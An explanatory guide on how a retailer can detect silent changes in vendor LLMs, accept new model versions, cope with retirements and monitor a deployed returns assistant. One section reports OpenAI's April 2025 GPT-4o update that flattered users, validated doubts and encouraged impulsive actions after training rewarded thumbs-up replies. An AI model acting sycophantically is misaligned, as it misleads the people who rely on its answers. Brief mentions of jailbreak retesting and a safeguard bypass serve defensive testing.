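### The 2023 study and what it measured

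*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

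The first version of the study used only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its result, a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the study had tested only primes, this change in guessing looked like a collapse in ability.

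Chen and colleagues' later figures, which include composites, allow a check:

| GPT-4 version | Primes it got right | Composites it got right |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% |

The June version did answer "composite" almost every time. The March version did better on composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's description implies, probably because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which are the easy ones. Their main point still holds, and it also applies to the code. The June version added text around its code, and the study counted the added text as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

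A change in a model's behavior can break a deployer's product even if the model is as capable as before. If the retailer's software expects only an order number and the model starts adding a polite sentence, refunds stop. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products built on these models. On questions about prime numbers, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, so a record of reply lengths would have revealed the change.

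The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it isn't evidence that a pinned version changed in secret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more recent case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that was not a pinned version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper notes that Chen and colleagues found one version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they repeated the questions. A deployer needs a baseline like this before it can conclude from a difference in answers that the model has changed.

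### Log-probability tracking

Rerunning a benchmark is an expensive way to detect a change, because each answer carries so little information. A right answer looks the same whether the model was 60% or 99% sure of it. Some endpoints will also return the probabilities behind the answer, as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these in a test that needs only one token of output:

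1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Endpoints that support this return between five and 20.
2. Do this $N$ times to build a reference, and $N$ times again later.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability before and after, and take the mean absolute difference over all $m$ tokens:

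$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}} - \bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

Suppose the only tokens are "yes" and "no", with average log-probabilities of −0.31 and −1.31 in the reference, which correspond to 73% and 27%. A week later they are −0.36 and −1.20, or 70% and 30%. Then $S = (0.05 + 0.11)/2 = 0.08$.

Log-probabilities vary a little from request to request, so the 0.08 may be noise. A permutation test checks for this. The retailer pools all $2N$ responses, splits them at random into two groups of $N$ and recalculates $S$, repeating the split, say, 1,000 times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the random splits should often give values as large as the real one. If only three of the 1,000 splits reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.003, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

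A prompt of one meaningless letter, such as "x", is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model. A vendor that adjusts how its model answers medical questions will therefore also slightly alter the model's reply to "x".

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on five small open models and 290 altered copies, some with only one step of extra training. They used AUC to score how well each method told changed models from unchanged ones. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 (95% interval 0.864 to 0.958), and asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944). Model equality testing, which compares longer replies, scored 0.670. The first two intervals overlap a good deal, so the case for tracking rests more on its lower cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with tracking,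 $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour, and each test reuses responses from previous hours. Requesting ten new responses every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

### What the tracking found

Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

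| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which a customer might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. Tracking found no changes for OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is reassuring but limited evidence. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, counting only changes large enough to count in the tracking.

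No provider confirmed any of these changes, so they are only suspected. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A deployer that asks may learn no more than the researchers did, unless its contract entitles it to notice of changes.

The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large relay, did. Providers can also block the method. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" and keep a copy of the old model to answer it. A change that only makes replies stop sooner might not affect the first token.

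Tracking would also have been a poor defence against Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks. With one request an hour for 24 hours and 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the chance that at least one request reached a wrong server was about 18%, and a single odd response barely changes an average. Although the method is good at finding slight changes that affect every request, it can easily miss serious ones that affect few.

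### Tests that need only text

Most endpoints return nothing but the reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing (2025) works with that. The tester collects replies to the same prompts at two times and measures how alike they are, position by position. Let $\bar k$ be the average similarity between two replies. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(\text{before, before}) + \bar k(\text{after, after}) - 2\,\bar k(\text{before, after})$$

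Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is calculated here by adding the match rates within each period and subtracting twice the match rate between periods. If replies from the same period match in 30% of positions and replies from different periods match in 22%, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.44 = 0.16. It should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues used 25 prompts with 50-token replies. Much of the variation between such replies comes from the deliberate randomness of sampling, which probably explains why the method missed so many small changes.

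*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that removes most of that randomness by setting the temperature to 0. Even then, for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied and server noise determines which one appears. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the replies.

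To set up the test, the retailer sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps five that produce more than one first token. It then samples each of the five 50 times as a reference. For each check, it samples each prompt three times and compares the shares of each token with the reference:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{tokens}}\left|\text{share before} - \text{share now}\right|$$

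Suppose a prompt used to produce token A half the time and token B half the time, and now produces A in all three samples. The total variation (TV) distance is 0.5. By itself, this is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would produce three identical tokens a quarter of the time. The test averages over several prompts because the chance of an unchanged model doing this on all five is only $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%.

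On altered copies of nine open models, the border-input test reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The closest text-only alternative, model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 for $67. Between 73% and 78% of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input, depending on how hard the researchers searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

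One of the eight has a confirmed cause. On 29 January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI had listed the redirect in its public changelog, where customers could have read about it. The retailer should have somebody subscribe to every changelog its vendor publishes.

A third test suits a deployer that buys through a relay and suspects a substitution. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favourites. Miao and colleagues use five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as numbers or colours. They collect 1,000 answers to each from the model's official endpoint, then 50 answers to each from the relay, and compare the counts with Pearson's chi-squared test. If the official model picks 7 in 620 of 1,000 answers and the relay's does so in 18 of 50,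 then

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} \approx 13.5$$

and the p-value is about 0.0002. The test then combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. If the other four prompts show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5, the combined value is still only about 0.001.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and on all 240 ways of passing one off as another. On average, the evidence distinguished every substitution from honest service, even when both models came from the same family. For the four models they studied more closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. This was a controlled experiment, however, and a real relay could evade the test by sending suspicious-looking prompts to the genuine model.

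The test also often reported a mismatch when the researchers kept the right model but added a system prompt or changed the temperature. With GPT-6 Sol, it did so every time for the larger changes, such as adding a long irrelevant context. So a retailer can't accuse a relay of fraud on this evidence, because the relay may only have added a system prompt.

| Method | What the deployer needs | Cost | Sensitivity |
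|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | Text replies | $332 a year | AUC 0.878 |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log-probabilities | $0.14 a year | AUC 0.915 |
| Model equality testing | Text replies | $146 a year, or $67 at temperature 0 | AUC 0.670, or 0.88 at temperature 0 |
| Border-input test | Text replies at temperature 0, a visible first token, and a prompt that produces a tie | $2.20 a year | AUC 0.90 |
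| Choice-prompt test | Text replies and a trusted endpoint for the same model | $0.003 to $0.048 per check, plus $0.06 to $0.96 for the reference | Over 99.5% correct for four models, on whole-model substitution only |

The AUC figures come from two studies with different sets of altered models, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, at about the same price per request as log-probability tracking. The retailer should therefore use log-probabilities if its endpoint returns them and border inputs if not. If it buys through a relay, it should also add the choice-prompt test.

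### False alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in about one of every 20 checks of an unchanged model. If the retailer ran it every hour for a year, it could expect 24 × 365 × 0.05 = 438 false alarms and, at the rate in the ten-provider study, about one real change. With so many false alarms, its engineers would soon stop reading the alerts.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. To average one false alarm a year from hourly tests, the retailer needs a threshold of 1/8,760, or about 0.011%. The permutation test would then need tens of thousands of shuffles, because with 1,000 shuffles the smallest p-value above zero is 0.1%.

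Chauvin and colleagues used a much higher threshold when they tracked real endpoints. They compared one day's 24 responses with the next day's and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They would not have reported the difference of 0.08 in the example above, or many of the slight alterations that the method detected in the laboratory, so the 37 changes are probably an undercount. A deployer also can't expect both the laboratory's sensitivity and the field study's low rate of false alarms, because they come from different thresholds.

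Another remedy is to count only changes that last. In the border-input trial, a change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This filters out brief disturbances but delays detection by four days. It also misses faults that come and go.

The retailer may do best to confirm each alarm with a second test on new responses. One test a day at the 1% level gives an average of 3.65 false alarms a year. If the second test also uses the 1% level, both will be wrong only about once in 27 years. The second test needs new responses because two 24-hour windows that start an hour apart share 23 of their 24 responses, so their results will usually agree whether or not anything has changed.

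The calculation assumes that the noise stays the same over time, but server load varies with the time of day and affects the rounding. A reference collected on a quiet Sunday night could make Monday morning's outputs look like they came from a new model, so the retailer should spread its reference over at least a full week. It should also include every endpoint it monitors in the calculation, since three endpoints produce three times as many false alarms as one.

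### What to do after an alarm

A confirmed alarm means that the output differs from before. It doesn't reveal the cause, or whether the product is now better or worse. On one endpoint in the ten-provider study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers put down to a superficial change in how the software splits text. Customers would probably have noticed nothing. For the retailer, the next steps are these:

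1. Rule out its own changes. Somebody may have edited the system prompt or switched accounts. The monitoring request should bypass the retailer's prompt, documents and filters, so that only the vendor's side can set it off.
2. Read the vendor's changelog and status page, compare the system fingerprint if there is one, and send the vendor the dates and the data. If the same version is available by another route, run the test there too.
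3. Run the 500 cases on refunds, personal data and complaints from the release plan. Code scores them, so they need no readers and can start within minutes of the alarm. If a hard gate fails, staff should approve every refund until somebody finds the reason.
4. Check the form of the replies: their length, how often the assistant refuses, how often it calls a tool, and whether the retailer's software can still read the result.
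5. Put the practice questions about returns to the assistant and compare its answers with the ones it gave at release. The old model may no longer exist, so this works only if the retailer saved those answers.
6. Read a sample of conversations from before and after the date of the change, and look for a rise in complaints. A rise could also come from customers asking about different things, such as Christmas returns.

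The LLM judge needs the same protection, because it usually runs on a vendor's model too. If the judge becomes stricter, the assistant will suddenly seem worse. The retailer can check by having the judge score the 250 replies that people have already labelled. Those replies haven't changed, so if the verdicts shift by more than they usually do between runs, the judge has changed.

If these tests find nothing wrong, the retailer records the date and starts a new reference. If they show a difference, the retailer has to decide whether the changed model is still acceptable, as it would for a version the vendor had announced. A fault that affects one request in a hundred can escape all of these tests, so customer-service staff should have a quick way to flag odd replies, with the time and the conversation attached, and somebody should look at the flags every day.

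## Deciding whether to accept a new model version

When a vendor releases a new model, the retailer can stay on its pinned version or set its product to always use the vendor's latest model. It can also keep a second vendor's model ready in case it loses access to the first.

Pinning a model version keeps the retailer's release tests valid until the vendor retires that version. Following the latest model avoids a large migration later, but each update reaches customers before the retailer has tested it. OpenAI's "chat-latest" model name, for example, points to a model that OpenAI updates regularly, according to its *Changelog*. Automatic updates may suit a drafting tool if an employee reads everything it writes, but the retailer needs more control over an assistant that pays refunds. A second vendor helps only if the retailer has already tested its product on that vendor's model. Otherwise,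 the retailer would have to launch an untested product in an emergency. The retailer should probably pin a version and keep a tested substitute from another company.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned to a fixed version. OpenAI puts dates in many of its version names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, while Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 only as claude-opus-5-5. The retailer should ask each vendor whether the model behind a name can change.

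### How long a pinned version lasts

Under its retirement policy as of 18 November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*.

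| Version | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown, from the date in its name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Nearly 15 months |

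OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, half of what its policy promised. It lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice, and a developer on its forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". A deployer shouldn't treat a policy on a website as a contractual promise.

Retirement dates can also differ when a deployer rents the same model through a cloud company. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude service that Google manages. As of April 2026, Microsoft kept OpenAI's generally available models on its Azure cloud for at least 12 months, with another six months for existing customers. An answer on Microsoft's support forum gives two retirement dates for one small model, 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and 1 October for several other types. Azure customers can choose whether a deployment stays on its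 version or upgrades when that version expires. If the retailer chose to stay, its assistant would stop working on the retirement date, while upgrading would keep the assistant running on a model that nobody at the retailer had tested.

Google promised in its late 2025 documentation to give two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" Gemini name. A retailer considering Gemini should check whether that is still the policy.

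Vendors retire testing tools too. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its Evals product, which customers used to test their applications, and its store of reusable prompts. The retailer should therefore keep its own copies of its test cases, past results and system prompts.

### The acceptance procedure

Sixty days is tight for the work below, so the retailer should start when a suitable replacement comes out instead of waiting for a retirement notice. Anthropic recommends replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, 122 days before Opus 4.5's retirement date. A customer that started then had about twice the 60 days.

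1. Run the test set on both versions with identical settings, including the system prompt, documents, filters and tools. Rerun the old version instead of reusing its old scores, because the documents or the LLM judge may have changed since. Some settings can't match. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, so a retailer that ran Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 can't do the same with Opus 5.5. It also can't use the border-input test to watch Opus 5.5 for unannounced changes.
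2. Adapt the system prompt to the new version and test again. If the old model was too brief and the prompt told it to explain everything, a wordier model may bury the deadline in five paragraphs. Engineers should tune the prompt on the practice cases and save the held-back ones for the final check.
3. Repeat the red-team findings with fresh wording, then spend a day or two on new attacks, because a newer model can be easier to jailbreak, as both GPT-6.2 models were.
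4. Run the new version beside the old one on real messages, without showing customers its replies.
5. Move a small share of customers to the new version, then increase the share in stages.

### Comparing two versions on 500 cases

Suppose the retailer keeps 500 difficult cases for comparing versions, including past failures and red-team attacks. The first step gives these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
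|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 440 | 12 | 452 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

The pass rate rises from 90.4% to 94.0%. To see whether that could be luck, the retailer looks only at the 42 cases on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, about 21 of these would favour each one. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

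$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(12-30)^2}{12+30} \approx 7.7$$

Here $b$ is the number of cases that only the old version passes, and $c$ the number that only the new version passes. If the two versions were equally good, a value this large would occur only about 0.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 1.1 to 6.1 percentage points. If the retailer had tested each version on a different 500 cases and got the same pass rates, the interval would have been wider, from 0.3 to 6.9 points.

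The new version is very probably better on cases like these, but it fails 12 that used to pass. Somebody should read all 12 and run each one ten times on both versions. If the new version fails a case every time and the old one never does, the problem is real. If both versions fail it about one time in ten, the difference in the first run was probably chance.

Suppose a retailer tests a new model version on 500 cases, and it does better than the old version on 30 and worse on 12. Eleven of the 12 failures are minor, such as a missing link to the returns form. In the twelfth, a customer asks about postage and cancels her order in the last line of her message. The new version answers the question but doesn't pass the cancellation on to staff. The retailer's release plan rules out any version that loses a cancellation, so this one case changes the decision from accept to reject, despite the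 30 gains. The engineers can change the prompt or write code that checks every message for a cancellation. They then have to rerun all 500 cases, because a fix for one can break another.

If the old version also loses the cancellation in any of the ten reruns, the live product has the same fault. The retailer should fix it immediately, whether or not it accepts the new version.

Liang recommends paired tests like McNemar's and, separately, a rule of no critical safety failures. For the most important subsets of cases, Liang also proposes a gate of "no statistically significant regression". This gate is too lenient when the subset is small. Suppose the new version fails four of 50 complaint cases that the old version passed, and passes none that the old version failed. If the two versions were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be $2 \times 0.5^4$, or 12.5%.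 That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the new version would pass the gate despite getting worse on 8% of the subset. It would take six new failures, with no new passes, to fail the gate. Setting a maximum number of new failures in advance is safer.

### Trying the new version on real traffic

To test the new version without showing customers its replies, the retailer's software sends it a copy of each customer's message and stores the reply. Any refund the new version requests must go to a dummy ledger, or some customers will be paid twice. The retailer can compare the two versions only one reply at a time, because a customer's second message responds to what the old version wrote. If the new model comes from another vendor, the retailer also has to check that its own privacy notice lets it send customers' messages to that vendor.

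A week of traffic is about 9,200 conversations, which is too many for staff to read, but code can compare the two versions' refund decisions. If one conversation in ten involves a refund and the versions disagree on 5% of those, staff have about 46 conversations to read. In some of them, the old version will have made the mistake.

Next, the retailer moves perhaps 5% of customers to the new version for two weeks, which covers about 920 conversations. It should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that nobody switches version halfway through a complaint. A trial of this size will reveal common faults, but a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand has about a 40% chance of not appearing.

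The retailer should decide before switching what would make it return to the old version, for example any hard-gate failure or a doubling in the share of conversations passed to staff. Going back means restoring the old prompt and filters as well as the old model, because the engineers adapted the new prompt to the new version. This is possible only while the old version is still available, so if the retailer finishes the switch a month before the shutdown date, it has a month to reverse the decision.

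### How OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o

A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them when it shouldn't. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was much more sycophantic than the previous version. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two posts about the episode.

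The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail on the cause and the decision. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

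Before release, OpenAI had these results:

- Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
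- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their hands-on testing.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A deployer can also change the prompt first and then restore the old version, if it has a tested emergency prompt ready.

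OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

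A deployer's ordinary tests could easily have missed this fault, because most ask a neutral question with one right answer. Sycophancy appears when the customer has an opinion. The retailer could ask the same 100 questions twice, first neutrally and then from a customer who confidently states the wrong answer ("I've got 60 days, haven't I?"). Suppose these are the results:

| | Old version | New version |
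|---|---|---|
| Right when the question is neutral | 92 | 93 |
| Of those, wrong once the customer insists | 4 | 15 |

The new version looks slightly better on neutral questions alone, but the pairs show that it gives in to customers nearly four times as often as the old one. The retailer should add longer conversations, including one in which an angry customer wants the assistant to agree that the staff are thieves. In another, a customer could want to hear that her heater is safe because it smokes only a little.

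Customer ratings won't reveal the fault and may hide it. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 60 days to return her boots will probably be pleased with the reply, and may not discover the error until she sends them back on day 50. The retailer should therefore check a sample of highly rated replies against its policy. It also needs a rule that when a tester says a version feels wrong, somebody collects examples and turns them into test cases before the head of customer service decides whether to accept it.

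### When the switch isn't the deployer's choice

A vendor can retire a model from some products and keep it in others. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with no change to the API. API access ends in January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. On 5 November, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the cybersecurity preview of GPT-5.5 on 1 February 2027, but as of 18 November it had listed no API shutdown for the ordinary GPT-5.5. A retailer that rents the ordinary model has no deadline yet, but it should already be testing a successor.

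Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 without notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026 to suspend access for all foreign nationals. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

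Fable 5 returned from a suspension with different safeguards. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic had added a classifier to block a reported way around the model's protections. The classifier caught that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more legitimate programming requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a testing group, said Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the new safeguards. Nobody has independently verified those scores, and a returns assistant would have little reason to trigger a cybersecurity filter. Still, a deployer should treat a model that returns after a suspension as a new version and test it again, even if its name is the same.

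A change of ownership can also threaten a deployer's access to models. Cursor, the coding tool whose support bot had invented a login policy, used models from several companies. SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November because it did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but said Cursor would get no new models during that period.

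OpenAI never cut off access. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that covers the GPT-6 models and has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

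Cursor was well placed to survive losing OpenAI's models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served only 5% of its customers. Anthropic said it would keep supplying Claude. A retailer with one vendor and no tested substitute would have spent those 76 days rebuilding its product, then learned that it could have kept its vendor.

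To have a tested substitute, the retailer needs an account with a second vendor, a system prompt adapted to that vendor's model, and recent tests in which the model passed every hard gate. The retailer should rerun those tests every few months and after any change to its documents or refund software. If the substitute passes the hard gates but gives weaker answers, the retailer can still use it for simple questions and send the rest to staff.

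### Notice and rollback terms to ask for

From the seller of a finished assistant, which is more likely to negotiate than a large model vendor, the retailer could ask for these:

- At least 90 days' written notice before a model version changes, starting only when the retailer can test the replacement.
- Notice of changes to filters, default settings and hidden instructions as well as to the model. For an urgent security fix, the seller could give notice on the same day.
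- Both versions available side by side for at least 60 days.
- A right to return to the previous version for 30 days after the switch, with a time limit, such as four hours, for the seller to restore it.
- The seller's own test results for the new version, including the cases that used to pass and now fail.
- If a government order or a change of ownership ends the service, prompt notice, a refund of prepaid fees, and a copy of the retailer's prompts and conversation records.

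The Fable 5 order also raises the question of who would check users' nationality if a model became available only to certain nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this.

A seller can't reliably promise more notice than its own supplier gives it. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice before shutting down a model and the seller spends 25 of them on its own tests, the retailer gets 35. A seller that offers 90 days should be able to explain how it would keep the old version running, such as through a longer contract with its supplier or by running an open-weight model on its own servers. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so the retailer can ask whether the seller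 has arranged this and what it would cost.

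## Monitoring the product in use

Once the assistant is live, customers choose the questions instead of the retailer, and somebody has to notice when the answers go wrong. There are few agreed methods for doing this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field for NIST, which published it in March as AI 800-4. The team held three online workshops in 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium, and read 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers the same way.

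AI 800-4 therefore records what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't measure how common each difficulty is or recommend methods. Its workshop quotations come from notes, and the papers it reviews go up to June 2025.

Several of the reported gaps affect the retailer directly. Practitioners said they lacked baselines for judging a live system and thresholds for deciding when to act on a difference. The correct answers needed to check live replies often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist, and logs are scattered across systems. People mostly asked how to measure whether a product still works, but for compliance they mostly asked what to measure. Remarks about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop material than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected the subject.

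### Signals for the returns assistant

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. For the retailer, they could turn into these signals:

| Category | Signal | Source | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does it still work as intended? | Failures in 400 random conversations a week | Human reviewers | Head of customer service | Start a diagnosis when the alarm described below goes off |
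| Functionality | Wrong or repeated refunds | Code compares payments with orders every day | Finance manager | After one case, staff approve every refund |
| Operational: is the service consistent? | Errors, slow replies, failed document searches | Server logs | Engineer on duty | Send customers to staff until it recovers |
| Human factors: is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who write again within a week | Chat and email records | Customer-service team | If the share rises by a quarter, read 50 of the conversations |
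| Security: can people attack or misuse it? | Refund requests that the refund software rejected | Refund log | Fraud investigator | Look for a shared wording and add it to the tests |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Cancellations and complaints without a staff ticket | Code, then a person | Legal team | Contact the customer the same day |
| Large-scale impacts: does it do people good? | Refusals of refunds to customers who write poor English | Quarterly sample | Head of customer service | Read the refusals and compare them with similar cases |

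Each signal needs an owner because an alert sent to a whole department may get no response. The list of signals should also stay short. For example, Maiorano's release gate, described earlier, first measured task success and helpfulness separately. Maiorano merged the two measures after finding that they ranked the 38 test runs identically, because both used the same checks.

### What to log

For each conversation, the retailer should store:

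- the messages, with their times, and whether a person took over;
- the versions of the system prompt, filters and documents;
- the model name that the vendor returned, with the system fingerprint if there is one, and the vendor's number for each request;
- the passages that the search fetched;
- every tool request, and what the refund software actually did;
- what each filter blocked.

Each conversation should have a number that appears in all of these records. Otherwise, an engineer who wants to know why a customer got an $85 refund has to match the chat log, the search log and the refund ledger by timestamp, which is slow and sometimes impossible when dozens of people are chatting at once.

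The log should include both the tool request and its result. If it contains only the assistant's messages, a failed refund looks the same as a successful one.

### Which conversations to read

The assistant handles about 9,200 conversations a week. At three minutes each, one person can read 400 of them in 20 hours. Software should choose the 400 at random from all the week's conversations, including those that customers abandoned, and nobody should be able to replace the ones it chooses.

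A random sample contains few of the conversations most likely to cause harm, so staff should read extra ones about refunds, injuries and formal complaints. They can't simply add the results together. Say one conversation in ten involves a refund, so the random 400 include 40 of them, and staff read another 160:

| Kind | Share of all conversations | Read | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
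| Refunds | 10% | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 90% | 360 | 6 | 1.7% |

Dividing 18 failures by 560 conversations gives a failure rate of 3.2%, which is too high because refunds make up over a third of the conversations read but only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting the rates for refunds (6.0%) and other conversations (1.7%) by their share of traffic gives 0.1 × 6.0% + 0.9 × 1.7%, or about 2.1%.

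An LLM judge can score all 9,200 conversations. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97, as measured earlier, and the true failure rate is 2%, it will flag about 147 of the 184 failures, along with 270 acceptable conversations. A reviewer can read those 417 in 21 hours, about as long as the random sample takes, and will find 147 failures instead of eight.

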